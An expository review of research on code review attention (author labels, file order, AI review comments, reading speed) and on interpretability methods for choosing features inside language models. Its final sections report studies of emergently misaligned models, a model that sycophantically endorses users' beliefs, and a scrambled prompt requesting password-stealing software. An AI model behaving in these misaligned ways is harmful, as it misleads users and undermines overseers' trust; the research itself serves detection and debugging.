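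Reviewers often know who wrote a change before they read it. Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, had 37 computer science students judge 60 small pull requests in a brain scanner. Each pull request began with a picture of its supposed author, a woman, a man or a computer. The researchers assigned the pictures at random, and different students saw the same code attributed to different authors.

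The students accepted 84.4% of the pull requests with a woman's picture, 79.7% of those with a man's and 78.0% of those with a computer's. They also decided slightly faster when they saw a woman, taking 20.8 seconds against 21.7 for the others. Huang and colleagues conclude that there is both a gender difference and a bias against machines. The evidence that a woman's picture raised acceptance is stronger than the evidence of a bias against machines, because the gap between men and machines is less than two points and could easily be chance with about 570 decisions for each type of picture.

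The students' comments afterwards did not match this. Nearly all of them reported no difference between code by women and code by men, but remarks that the supposedly machine-written code was worse outnumbered remarks that it was better by 23 to 8, although people had written all of it. The experiment shows that the apparent author can change a verdict, but the researchers did not measure whether the students' decisions were correct, so it does not show that the apparent author makes people miss faults.

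Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested how labelling code as AI-generated affects the way people review it. Thirty-two practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed four Python files while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Some passages carried a note that an AI tool had generated them, along with the prompt it had supposedly received. The tool was fictional, and human programmers had written all the code before October 2021. Each passage had the label for some reviewers and not for others.

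People looked longer at a passage when it had the label. The difference was negligible for very short passages, about five seconds (a third more) for a six-line passage, and about 15 seconds (60% more) for a 25-line passage. The label did not change how far their eyes jumped from point to point. Short jumps usually mean close reading, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time without being more thorough.

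The measurements don't fully support that conclusion, because a reviewer who rereads a passage makes jumps of the same length and may notice something the second time. The researchers planted faults in the files but deliberately did not count who found them. The extra time may therefore have been useful, as the link between time and faults in the study by Baum and colleagues would suggest, or it may have been wasted.

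The label also affected what some reviewers looked for. Twenty of the 32 said they had judged all the code alike, but 12 said they had used different criteria for the AI passages. Those who trusted AI expected its logic to be sound and checked the style, while those who distrusted it concentrated on the logic. The same label can therefore lead reviewers to catch different faults, depending on whether they already trust AI. Khojah and colleagues also describe an earlier eye-tracking study by Bertram and others, in which reviewers looked less at the code and more at its tests when they believed a machine had written the code.

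In Huang's experiment, students spent no longer on machine-written code than on code written by men. The two results may not conflict, because the students had at most 25 seconds for each decision and were already using most of it.

### Telling reviewers where to start and what to look for

A team can try to direct reviewers' attention with instructions. Some programmers recommend reading a change's tests, the small programs that check whether the main code works, before the main code. In *Test-Driven Code Review*, Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019) tried this with 92 participants, most of them developers. The researchers planted bugs in the code, along with problems such as misleading names that make code harder to maintain. Some participants saw the tests first, some saw the main code first, and some reviewed only the main code.

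| | Tests first | Main code first | Main code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs found in the main code | 28% | 33% | 28% |
| Maintainability problems found in the main code | 8% | 21% | 18% |
| Bugs found in the tests | 40% | 17% | – |
| Maintainability problems found in the tests | 18% | 13% | – |
| Average time | 7 min 11 s | 6 min 27 s | 5 min 29 s |

People who started with the tests found more than twice as many of the bugs in the tests, but fewer than half as many of the maintainability problems in the main code. Spadini and colleagues found no significant difference in the other two rates or in the time taken. Two experienced reviewers who did not know which order each person had used also rated the comments equally good. Changing the order therefore shifted attention without increasing it. Whether that is an improvement depends on what a team most needs to find. Most teams review files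 in the order their tool shows them, and two developers the researchers interviewed said that following this order kept them from skipping a file.

Checklists and other detailed reading instructions have a longer history, and experiments on them have had mixed results. Uwano and colleagues summarise experiments in which checklists, the most common method in industry, were no more efficient than reading without instructions. In a trial by Thelin and others, people who read from the software users' point of view found 1.2 to 1.5 times as many faults as people with a checklist. Another team found checklists better than giving each reviewer a role such as tester or designer, and several found no difference between methods. Spadini and colleagues describe similarly contradictory results for "scenarios", which give more specific instructions than a checklist.

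Uwano and colleagues think the results vary so much because reviewers differ from one another more than methods do. In Thelin's trial, results varied much more among people using the same method than between methods. A small experiment can therefore favour either method depending on who is in each group.

There is less evidence about time. Baum and colleagues mention a reading technique that Dunsmore and others designed for faults spread over several places. It did not significantly increase the share of faults that people found, but in a later experiment, a different team reported that people found more faults per hour with it.

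An earlier reviewer's comment can also act as an instruction. Fregnan and colleagues recount another experiment by Spadini, with a different team, that tested whether a comment about one bug would make people look for more of the same type and overlook other types. The team expected this effect but did not find it. The comment did help people find a type of bug they would not normally have looked for, by reminding them that it existed, and it did not make them worse at finding the rest. This is more encouraging than the letter-search experiment by Becker and colleagues, where repeated planted targets drew people's eyes towards similar-looking things, but one comment is a much weaker influence than 50 practice trials.

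### Comments written by AI

Reviewers now often start with a list of comments from an AI system. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) compared 72 reviews by 29 developers. Each review covered a small program with one to seven planted faults. A third of the reviews started with no comments, a third with comments by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4, and a third with comments that covered every planted fault. The researchers wrote this last set themselves and presented it as the work of an AI, to see what would happen if such tools became much better. Reviewers could keep, change or delete any comment and add their own.

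| Average per review, unless stated | No comments supplied | ChatGPT's comments | Complete comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied comments | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that the reviewer kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted faults in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

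People who started from ChatGPT's comments wrote longer reviews that raised more issues, but they reported no more of the planted faults than people who worked alone. The additional issues were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The planted faults averaged 2.2, the other issues that unaided reviewers found averaged 1.8, and the other issues that ChatGPT raised averaged 1.6. The two raters agreed only moderately, so the difference between 1.8 and 1.6 may not mean much.

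ChatGPT's comments already covered 42% of the planted faults on average, so a final figure of 50% looks poor. If reviewers kept all the correct comments, they found only about one in seven of the faults that ChatGPT had missed, whereas unaided reviewers found half of all the faults. This estimate is rough because it combines an average with a median, and the faults that ChatGPT missed may also have been harder for people to find. But not all of them were obscure. In one program, ChatGPT did not mention that the conversion to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of base 16.

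Tufano and colleagues attribute the result to where reviewers looked. Unaided reviewers commented on many different parts of a program, while those given comments mostly stayed near the lines the comments pointed to. In one program, three unaided reviewers raised a total of eight issues in places that only one of them commented on, while three reviewers who started from ChatGPT's comments raised three such issues. A second reviewer who starts from the same comments therefore adds less.

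The results were more encouraging for reviewers who had the complete comments. They reported 5.6 further issues on average. Unaided reviewers reported 7.7 issues, but roughly two of those were planted faults, so both groups found about the same number of other problems. A good list evidently need not stop people from searching. But the complete comments covered every planted fault, so the experiment could not measure how well those reviewers would have noticed a serious omission.

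Neither type of comment made a significant difference to reviewers' total time, the time they spent on the code or the time they spent writing. Even with a complete and correct list, reviewers had to understand each comment and check it against the code. The comments did not make reviewers more confident either.

GPT-4's successors find far more faults in code, so reviews that start from their comments should contain more of the real faults, as the reviews with complete comments did. Reviewers would then contribute mainly by finding the faults that the AI still misses, which people did badly in this experiment.

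An AI reviewer can also miss most of the issues that people raise. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT-4's reviews of 240 pull requests with 739 comments in which people had asked for changes to the same code. ChatGPT recommended about 2.4 times as many changes as the human reviewers but spotted only 10% of the issues they had reported. The human comments are not a complete list of what was wrong, so some of ChatGPT's other suggestions may have been good. Still, a person who follows the AI's comments will spend much of the review on issues that the human reviewers had not raised.

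Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI's comments only after they have submitted their own. One of the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues supports that order, but the code experiment did not test it, so its benefit for code review is still a guess. Reviewers would not save time, because they would have to do a full review first, but the AI's comments did not save time in the code experiment either, where reviewers saw them first.

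## Records of real code review and surveys of developers

Nobody has a full list of the faults in a real project, so people who study past reviews have to infer what reviewers missed from what happened to the code later. The largest such study, *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), used 330,343 pull requests with at least two files from 182 open-source projects to test whether files further down the list of changed files were more likely to need a bug fix afterwards.

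### Inferring a miss from a later fix

The method follows each file from one pull request to the next. Suppose a file changes in pull request 10 and again in pull request 33. If a commit (a saved set of edits) in number 33 changes the file and its message contains a word such as "bug", "fix", "crash" or "fail", the researchers conclude that the reviewers of number 10 probably missed a fault in that file. They also note where the file stood in the list for number 10. Two experienced developers checked 384 commits by hand and agreed with 97% and 99% of the labels. This shows that the keywords reliably identify commits that fix bugs, but not that the bug was already there when the earlier reviewers saw the file.

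The data contain 756,814 cases in which a file changed again, and in 57.5% of them the next change was a bug fix by this definition. This figure excludes files that nobody changed again, so it is not the share of reviewed files that were faulty. It rises from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for files in 30th. The correlation between position and later fixes is only 0.022, which accounts for about 0.05% of the variation. Rahman and colleagues reply that a small effect can still add up when a tool's default order repeats it in every pull request. That is a fair point if position causes the later fixes, but there are several other possible causes.

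The size of the pull request could affect comparisons between file positions. Only pull requests with at least 30 files have a file in 30th position, and files in pull requests with more than 20 files had a fairly high rate of later fixes (over 59%) regardless of position. None of the reported tests compares positions within pull requests of the same size.

The type of file is another possible explanation. Review tools sort files by full path, which often depends on what a file does. In the usual layout of a Java project, for example, the folder "main" comes before the folder "test". Developers who fix a bug often add a test for it, so the bug-fixing commit changes the test file even if nothing was wrong with it. This could raise the rate near the bottom of the list even if reviewers missed nothing. Rahman and colleagues found similar patterns when they repeated their analysis on program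 code alone, but they selected the code by file extension, which tests usually share with the code they check.

The researchers also did not control for how complex a file is or how often it changes, both of which help predict bugs. They suggest that core files, which are often more fault-prone, may tend to have names that sort early. If so, this would hide part of a real position effect. Many reviewers also ignore the listed order, which would weaken any effect in the data. The true effect of position could therefore be larger or smaller than it appears in the records. The controlled test by Fregnan and colleagues remains much better evidence that position matters.

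The rate of later fixes fell and then rose with size. It was over 60% for pull requests with two or three files, 35% for those with ten, and over 59% for those with more than 20. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context and very large ones overload them. But small pull requests may also have high rates because some are the first of several attempts to fix the same bug. The dip at ten files also covers little of the data, since the small overall effect of size (a Cramér's V of 0.095, on a scale from 0 to 1) means that pull requests with rates as low as 35% can contain at most about 4% of the files. This evidence is too weak to justify aiming for ten files, and the researchers advise against a universal target.

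### What comments measure

Review tools store every comment, so researchers often use comments to measure attention. Rahman and colleagues found that each additional file in a pull request cuts the odds that a given file receives any comment by about 8.7%. These reductions compound, so compared with a two-file pull request, the odds are about half as high with ten files and about a fifth as high with 20.

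This is consistent with reviewers spreading limited attention over more files. Large pull requests may also contain more files that need no comment, such as those in which a developer only updated a name. The model does not include a file's position, so it cannot show whether the files at the bottom lose the most attention.

Files that later needed a fix had been slightly more likely to receive comments, with 17% higher odds after allowing for the size of the pull request. Rahman and colleagues call this an "attention-effectiveness gap", since visible activity did not go with fewer later bugs. Comments may still be useful, because complicated files probably attract both comments and bugs. Also, if a comment leads the author to remove a fault before the code is merged into the project, that fault is not counted among the later fixes.

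There are other reasons not to treat the number of comments as the number of faults found. Many comments are questions or remarks about style, and earlier research by Beller and others found that about three-quarters of the problems raised in review concern maintainability and the rest concern how the program works. A reviewer can also read a file closely, find nothing wrong and leave no comment.

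### What developers say about file order

*Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) surveyed 1,355 developers, most of them very experienced, before studying the records. About 42% said they go through files in alphabetical order. The most common approaches among the others were starting with the files that seem most important and reading related files together.

Only 10% of respondents considered alphabetical order the best, 54% considered it suboptimal, and 36% were neutral. Respondents who follow the order liked it no better than those who don't. Those who defended it mostly said it is predictable, so they know where to find a file, and that order hardly matters in a small change.

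According to the paper's abstract, 63.9% of developers were concerned that the default order might make them miss bugs. That figure combines two answers to a question about whether file order had ever affected their ability to find bugs: about 8% said yes, and the rest said maybe. "Maybe" is a reasonable answer, since developers can't know what they missed, but it is weaker than a fear of missing bugs. In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, about three-quarters of reviewers denied that position had affected them, so people may be more willing to accept that order can affect reviews in general than that it affected their own.

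According to the abstract, 57.6% of developers also report more context switching and fatigue from alphabetical order, but in the results that figure is the share who use an order other than alphabetical. Complaints about fatigue and uneven attention appear in 101 of 1,076 written answers. One developer wrote that "files starting with later letters get less attention", and another admitted to skipping files when too tired.

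About a fifth of respondents mentioned the problem of noticing that a file should have changed but didn't. No ordering of the files can solve this, because the unchanged file isn't in the list. A reviewer who relies on cues attached to the listed files will have nothing to direct them to it.

The respondents came from popular open-source projects and chose to answer, so people with strong opinions about review tools may be overrepresented. They may also describe their own habits inaccurately, but researchers can check their descriptions against the order in which people comment.

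### The order in which reviewers comment

Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues (2025), in *Not One to Rule Them All*, reconstructed that order for 23,241 pull requests from 100 Java and Python projects. They used only the first round of review and one reviewer per pull request, so that other people's comments would not affect the order. They counted a review as out of order if the reviewer went back up the list even once to leave a comment.

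By this measure, 44.6% of reviews were out of order, far fewer than if reviewers had picked files at random. The last column below gives the share expected from random picking, assuming one comment per file.

| Files with comments | Reviews out of order | Expected from random order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35% | 50% |
| 3 | 52% | 83% |
| 4 | 60% | 96% |
| 5 | 63% | 99% |

If some reviewers always followed the list and the others commented at random, these figures would imply that 30% to 38% followed it. This model is crude, but the result is not far from the survey's 42%. Even reviews that went out of order tended to follow alphabetical order when they covered many files, and they usually departed from it later. Bouraffa and colleagues suggest that reviewers fall back on the tool's order when a change is large, which is also when a position effect would do the most harm.

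The researchers then checked the 10,377 non-alphabetical reviews for other orders. About 21% went from the largest change to the smallest, and 18% began with the files most similar to the pull request's description. Of those that covered both tests and main code, 29% covered all the tests first. These figures are weak evidence of deliberate strategies, because the researchers did not calculate how many matches would occur by chance. Of the 2,134 reviews that went from largest to smallest, 84% had comments on only two files. With two files, a reviewer who ignored size could produce that order about half the time.

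Reviewers who went out of order commented on a larger share of the files, 42.1% compared with 39.0%. Bouraffa and colleagues therefore propose that tools support out-of-order reviews. But someone who comments on more files has more chances to go back up the list, so commenting widely would make reviews look out of order even if order had no effect on coverage. The order of comments also differs somewhat from the order of reading, since some people read everything once before commenting.

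### Sorting by the size of the change

A tool could list the largest changes first, so that the order depends on size instead of being arbitrary. Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*, using records from IntelliJ IDEA, a large commercial program for writing code. They started with 51,566 reviews and kept 9,475 that had several files and at least one comment. The average review had about 15 changed files, of which fewer than two received comments.

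The researchers treated files with comments as the ones that needed attention and asked how near the top each order would have put them. One of their measures was the mean reciprocal rank:

mean reciprocal rank = average over reviews of 1 / (position of the first file with a comment)

A higher score means that reviewers reach such a file sooner. Alphabetical order scored 0.538 and sorting by size scored 0.560, a statistically significant but very small improvement. The improvement was larger for Kotlin files (from 0.448 to 0.538), while Java files showed little difference.

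The comparison is biased toward both alphabetical order and sorting by size. Reviewers had seen the files in alphabetical order when they made the comments, so files near the top had an advantage. Random order scored only 0.491, probably because of this bias. A large change also has more lines to comment on, so sorting by size would do well even if reviewers noticed the same number of problems per line everywhere.

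For the study of misses, the most relevant files are those that reviewers passed over in the first round and commented on later. In the 235 reviews with such files, sorting by size hardly helped to bring them forward (0.370 against 0.364). Size may therefore be of little use for finding what reviewers overlook, even if it is a reasonable guide to where they will comment. Developers don't seem keen on sorting by size either. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, only 20 responses asked for it, while 489 asked for files to be ordered by their dependencies on each other.

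A trial by Olewicki and others, which Bouraffa and colleagues describe, changed the order in which reviewers saw files. Software predicted which files would need comments or revisions and put them first. The 29 expert reviewers made 23% more comments than with the usual order, and identified the files that needed attention somewhat more accurately. This is more encouraging than a reanalysis of old comments, but the software learned what needs attention from past reviews, so it could overlook the same kinds of files that past reviewers did.

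### Reading speed and faults found

Records of reading speed come closer to measuring the speed-accuracy trade-off. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, which reports a study by a company that sells review tools, recommends reading fewer than 500 lines an hour and no more than 200 to 400 lines in one review. The blogger Conley quotes figures, apparently from the same study, in which reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour found more faults per line than average, while those who read more than 450 were below average in 87% of cases.

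Faults per line is a misleading measure of accuracy because it depends on how many faults the code contains. People can read clean, simple code quickly and will find little in it, so faster reviews would find fewer faults per line even if speed did no harm. Conley also doubts the study's conclusion that reviewers find faults at a steady rate, since the rate should depend on the quality of the code and the reviewer's experience.

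In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) measured the share of existing faults that a review removed. They analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs by developers following the Personal Software Process, in which people review their own work and log their time and faults. Slower reviews removed a larger share of the faults, even after the researchers allowed for the developers' ability. Developers who reviewed 200 lines an hour or less removed more than half of the faults in their code.

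The experiment by Baum and colleagues had roughly similar results. Reviewers found 59% of the faults at about 225 lines an hour and 35% at about 500 or more. In both studies people chose their own speed, so slowing down a particular reviewer might not help by the same amount. Reviewing one's own code also differs from reviewing a stranger's, because authors know what they meant to write and may read that instead of what is there. A limit in lines per hour does not translate directly to transcripts or features, which have no comparable unit of reading.

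### When AI doubles the number of changes

Reviewers can read carefully at 200 lines an hour only if the amount of code stays manageable. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double output, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached the target after ten months, by which time about 90% of its pull requests were labeled as written by AI.

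| | Before the target | At the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Lines in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times because the company also had more active developers. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many pull requests. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment.

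Because the total number of pull requests more than tripled, the number without human review grew faster than the percentages did. The number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, and the number without a human comment grew about fourfold. By the end, the average developer was changing about 12,500 lines a month, up from 5,200. At 200 lines an hour, reviewing one developer's monthly output would take about 63 hours instead of 26. Some of those lines need little reading, but few companies could spare that much time.

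Reviewers did not single out AI-written code for less attention. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, changes labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to receive a human review. The AI-labelled changes also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision. Human review became rarer across the whole company as the number of changes grew.

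Waiting times rose during 2025 and then fell, mainly because more changes skipped human review, which was slower. Among changes that received a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the surge, 114 hours at its peak and 73 hours in 2026. How much accuracy the company lost depends on which changes skipped human review and how good the AI reviewers were. It may have lost little if the skipped changes were mostly trivial.

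### Why a stable share of reverted changes does not settle the matter

The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly during the study. This is reassuring up to a point, because a flood of obviously broken code should have produced more reversals. But a reversal requires more than a fault:

share reverted = P(faulty) × P(somebody notices | faulty) × P(they undo the change | they notice)

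The share of changes reverted would stay the same if twice as many changes were faulty but people noticed only half as large a share of the faults. This could plausibly happen if fewer people read the code. Developers may also prefer to repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one, especially when AI makes repairs quick. Some faults, such as a security hole or code that is hard to maintain, can go unnoticed for years.

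He and colleagues therefore also looked at later repairs. Bug-fixing pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times as AI use increased, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Developers may have used AI to clear old bugs, or the new code may have had more bugs. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no access to the company's list of reported problems.

The researchers found that developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase within a week of merging an AI-written change. The developers were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they seem to have been busier in general. The check does not count repairs by anyone other than the original author or repairs made more than two weeks after the change. The researchers conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they accept that reviewers may have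 missed faults that these measures do not capture.

To find out, the company could ask experienced developers to carefully review a random sample of the changes that merged without a human comment. Reviewing 200 changes of the median size would take about 60 hours at 200 lines an hour.

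## Case reports: choosing parts inside a model

Researchers who want to know why a language model gave a particular answer have to choose what to inspect from as many as 30 million features, without the list of changed files that a code reviewer starts from. Some start from the answer and trace back to the features that contributed most to it. Others compare two versions of a model and look at the features that changed most. Either way, they read a few dozen or a few hundred features, and how they rank the features determines which ones.

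### From millions of features to one diagram

An attribution graph covers one token that the model produced after one prompt. Most features are left out because they are inactive on that prompt. In the largest set that Ameisen and colleagues extracted from Claude 3.5 Haiku, about 235 of the 30 million features are active at a typical token. Software then computes an attribution score for each connection between active features.

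A feature can also affect the output through other features, so the software has to count indirect routes before it prunes anything. It ignores the signs of the scores and scales those arriving at each node so that they add up to 1. If feature X supplies half the input to feature Y, and Y supplies 40% of the input to the output, the route from X through Y counts for 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. With the scaled scores in a matrix A, the sum over routes of every length is

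B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. B gives each feature's total influence on the output. The software ranks the nodes by influence and keeps them from the top down until they account for 80% of the total, then prunes the connections in a similar way with a threshold of 98%. With these default settings, the usual tenfold cut in nodes comes with a cut of about 500-fold in connections, at the cost of a fifth of the behaviour explained.

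Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand to get graphs of a manageable size, and they call them arbitrary. For one short prompt about an acronym, given to a small research model, other thresholds would have left very different amounts to read. The completeness score in the table measures the share of the input to the graph's important nodes that the remaining parts account for.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
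|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

In the last step, researchers label and group the remaining features by hand. They read each feature's top examples, the tokens it promotes and its connections, and group features that play the same role. In the "National Digital Analytics Group" example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so researchers combine the three into one box, called a supernode. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method they tried covered all the groupings they needed.

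The published diagrams are even smaller, because the researchers often leave out parts that are necessary but "boring", such as features that recognise a maths problem. They chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain, so the loss of a fifth applies only to the pruned graph, and the loss in the published diagrams is unknown.

The labels can also be wrong. The researchers plotted features' responses to all 10,000 two-digit addition problems and found numerous mistakes in labels they had based on ordinary text examples. They had thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. No such check exists for a feature that seems to concern refusal or deception, because nobody can list all the relevant inputs.

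*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports that fully annotating one graph can take a researcher one to two hours. At that rate, explaining every token of a 500-token reply would take three to six months of work. Researchers therefore have to choose which prompts and tokens to trace before they choose any features.

### What the graph leaves out

The graph shows what information moved between places in the text, but not why the model's attention moved it. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced its answer, "B", back to the letter B and to a feature that is active after the correct option. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers found many cases where this gap made the graphs "essentially useless", and focused their case studies on prompts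 where attention mattered less. The case studies are therefore a poor guide to how often the method would work on prompts that someone chose because they were dangerous.

The features also miss some of the model's activity, because the network that extracts them reproduces that activity imperfectly. The remainder appears in the graph as "error nodes", which have no label and no inputs to trace. In one test, a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals asked for password-stealing software, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. They suggest that the extraction network works poorly on text unlike its training data, and attacks on a model often use such text.

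The graph also leaves out inactive features, although a fault can occur because a feature is inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when the model recognises a name. When the model invents facts about someone, a reviewer needs to know why the "can't answer" features stayed off, but the graph does not show them by default. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". To do the same, a reviewer must first guess which prompts to compare.

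### How much work the ranking saves

In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) tested several ways of ranking features, given a fixed number to read, on two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. In one task, the model had to choose the right one of two names to complete a sentence. For each prompt, they kept only the top-ranked features and measured how much the reduced model's predictions differed from the original's. The table gives the results for Llama. A value of zero would mean identical predictions.

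| How the researchers ranked the features | Top 50 | Top 100 | Top 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By activation | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.32 |
| By attribution | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.85 |
| By attribution, with a check for joint effects | 1.22 | 1.12 | 0.85 |

Activation was a worse cue than attribution. The top 200 features by activation did no better than the top 50 by attribution, and matching the top 100 by attribution took about 4,000 randomly chosen active features. But even the best 200 features recovered only 43% of the full Llama model's preference for the correct name, so someone who read the whole list would still miss much of the explanation.

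A ranking that scores features one at a time can also drop those that matter mainly in combination. One Llama feature that detects words beginning with J fell just below the cut, although it strengthens another feature that detects given names. Chen and colleagues recovered it by testing features near the cut together with features they had already kept. With this check, 50 features worked about as well as 75 chosen without it. The check doesn't recover features far down the list, even if they depend heavily on another feature.

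Looking only at the top-ranked features also makes the model seem easier to understand than it is. On a code documentation task, explanations of the top 50 features scored higher for clarity than explanations of the top 100, whichever ranking the researchers used.

### Letting a language model read the list

Patel and colleagues use GPT-5 mini to label and group the features. It describes each feature based on five example texts and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses, then sorts the descriptions into groups. This costs about five cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with 585.

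The researchers tested the method on 100 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", where the model should represent Texas as an intermediate step before answering Austin. The software found a group for the intermediate step in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the right features were in the graph but the software didn't group them. In the third, the pruned graph contained no such feature. The researchers could tell these misses apart only because they already knew what the intermediate step should be.

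They then tried a search with no known answer. The software annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia, GPT-5.4 scored how interesting each graph was, and people read the ten that passed this filter. Two were interesting. In one, features for rivers were active before the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", apparently because it was going to name a river. Two in ten is a good yield, but it doesn't show how many of the other 990 graphs were worth reading.

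Patel and colleagues also compared their software's groups with groups made by people on 15 graphs, and the software's groups scored as well or better. But the tests favour the software because they rely on written descriptions of the features, and the software used such descriptions to form its groups. People also consider where a feature sits in the graph and what it connects to. On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to show structure that earlier researchers had found.

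Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ADAG* that the evidence people and software usually read, top examples and promoted tokens, is informative only if a feature's role is visible close to where it activates. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activity only in the first three layers. *ADAG* therefore groups units by which words in the prompt drive them and which outputs they affect, wherever in the text those are. For eight groups, automatic descriptions predicted the driving words about as well as human descriptions did (average scores of 0.77 and 0.78) and predicted the effects on the output better (0.81 against 0.65). The software could generate several descriptions and keep the one that scored best, which may account for some of that lead.

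### Reading the features that changed most

Model diffing starts from a change in the model rather than a particular answer. Researchers at OpenAI used it to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving harmful medical advice, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. They compared the model before and after such training and selected the features whose activations differed most. They then tested those features by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model writes and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

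*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) partly replicates this work with two models that anyone can download, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researcher ran each model before and after training it on bad medical advice, and averaged its activity just before it began to answer. Subtracting the first average from the second gave the direction in which training had shifted the model's activity. The researcher then compared this direction with those of all 131,072 features in a layer and kept the 200 (0.15%) that matched best.

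Claude then labelled these features from their top examples and rated how relevant each seemed to misalignment. A steering test with 32 two-option questions, such as whether to return a lost wallet, measured their effects. Using the labels, ratings and test results, the researcher looked through the 200 features and picked ten per model. The ten for Llama included features for evil role-play, psychological manipulation and scams, and the ten for Qwen included sarcasm and fictional villains. Removing the ten features from a single layer significantly lowered the rate of misaligned answers, though not to zero, without making the models incoherent.

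The result supports the idea that such features contribute to the behaviour, but it is much weaker evidence on whether the list is complete. The final choice favoured features that looked sinister, so a feature with a dull label and a moderate effect could easily have been left out. The sparse autoencoder had also learned its features from the original model, before the harmful training, so it might have had no feature for anything that training newly created. The size of a feature's change is also not a very specific sign of misalignment. To the researcher's surprise, the ten Llama features had also grown considerably stronger in a comparison model trained on good data, although less than in the misaligned one.

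### Why OpenAI moved from change to attribution

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes the limits of OpenAI's earlier method, which ranked features by how much they changed and tested only those that changed most. Steering and grading every feature was impractical because a set typically has two million. But the features that change most may not cause the behaviour, and the method could miss a feature that causes it but changed only a little. The method also needs two closely related models, one with the fault and one without.

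Their new method needs only the faulty model and some prompts that it sometimes answers well and sometimes badly. For each feature, they estimate how much less likely the bad answer would become if the feature's activity dropped to its average level:

attribution ≈ −(slope of the loss) × (activity − average activity)

The loss is lower when the model assigns the answer a higher probability, so a feature scores highly if it is unusually active and its activity makes the answer more likely. The researchers calculate the same score for the good answer to the same prompt, subtract it from the first score, and average the difference over many prompts. One calculation of slopes produces all two million scores, whereas testing the features directly would require a separate run of the model for each one.

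Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared the top 100 features by attribution with the top 100 by change in two cases. They used 35 pairs of answers for a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information, and 148 pairs for a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have. In both cases, more features on the attribution list could steer a model towards or away from the bad behaviour, and the average effect was larger. The same feature topped the attribution list both times and was also the strongest on either list for producing the two faults. Its top examples were long political arguments, but strengthening it made a model write violent and inflammatory text, so the researchers named it the "provocative" feature.

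This is good evidence that attribution is the better cue for explaining a behaviour that someone has already noticed. It is still an approximation, and it works poorly when a feature's effect levels off, because the slope there is almost flat and the feature can get a low score even though removing it completely would matter. Attribution also requires examples of the bad behaviour. A reviewer who does not yet know what is wrong with a new model has no such examples to put into the formula, but can still look for what changed.

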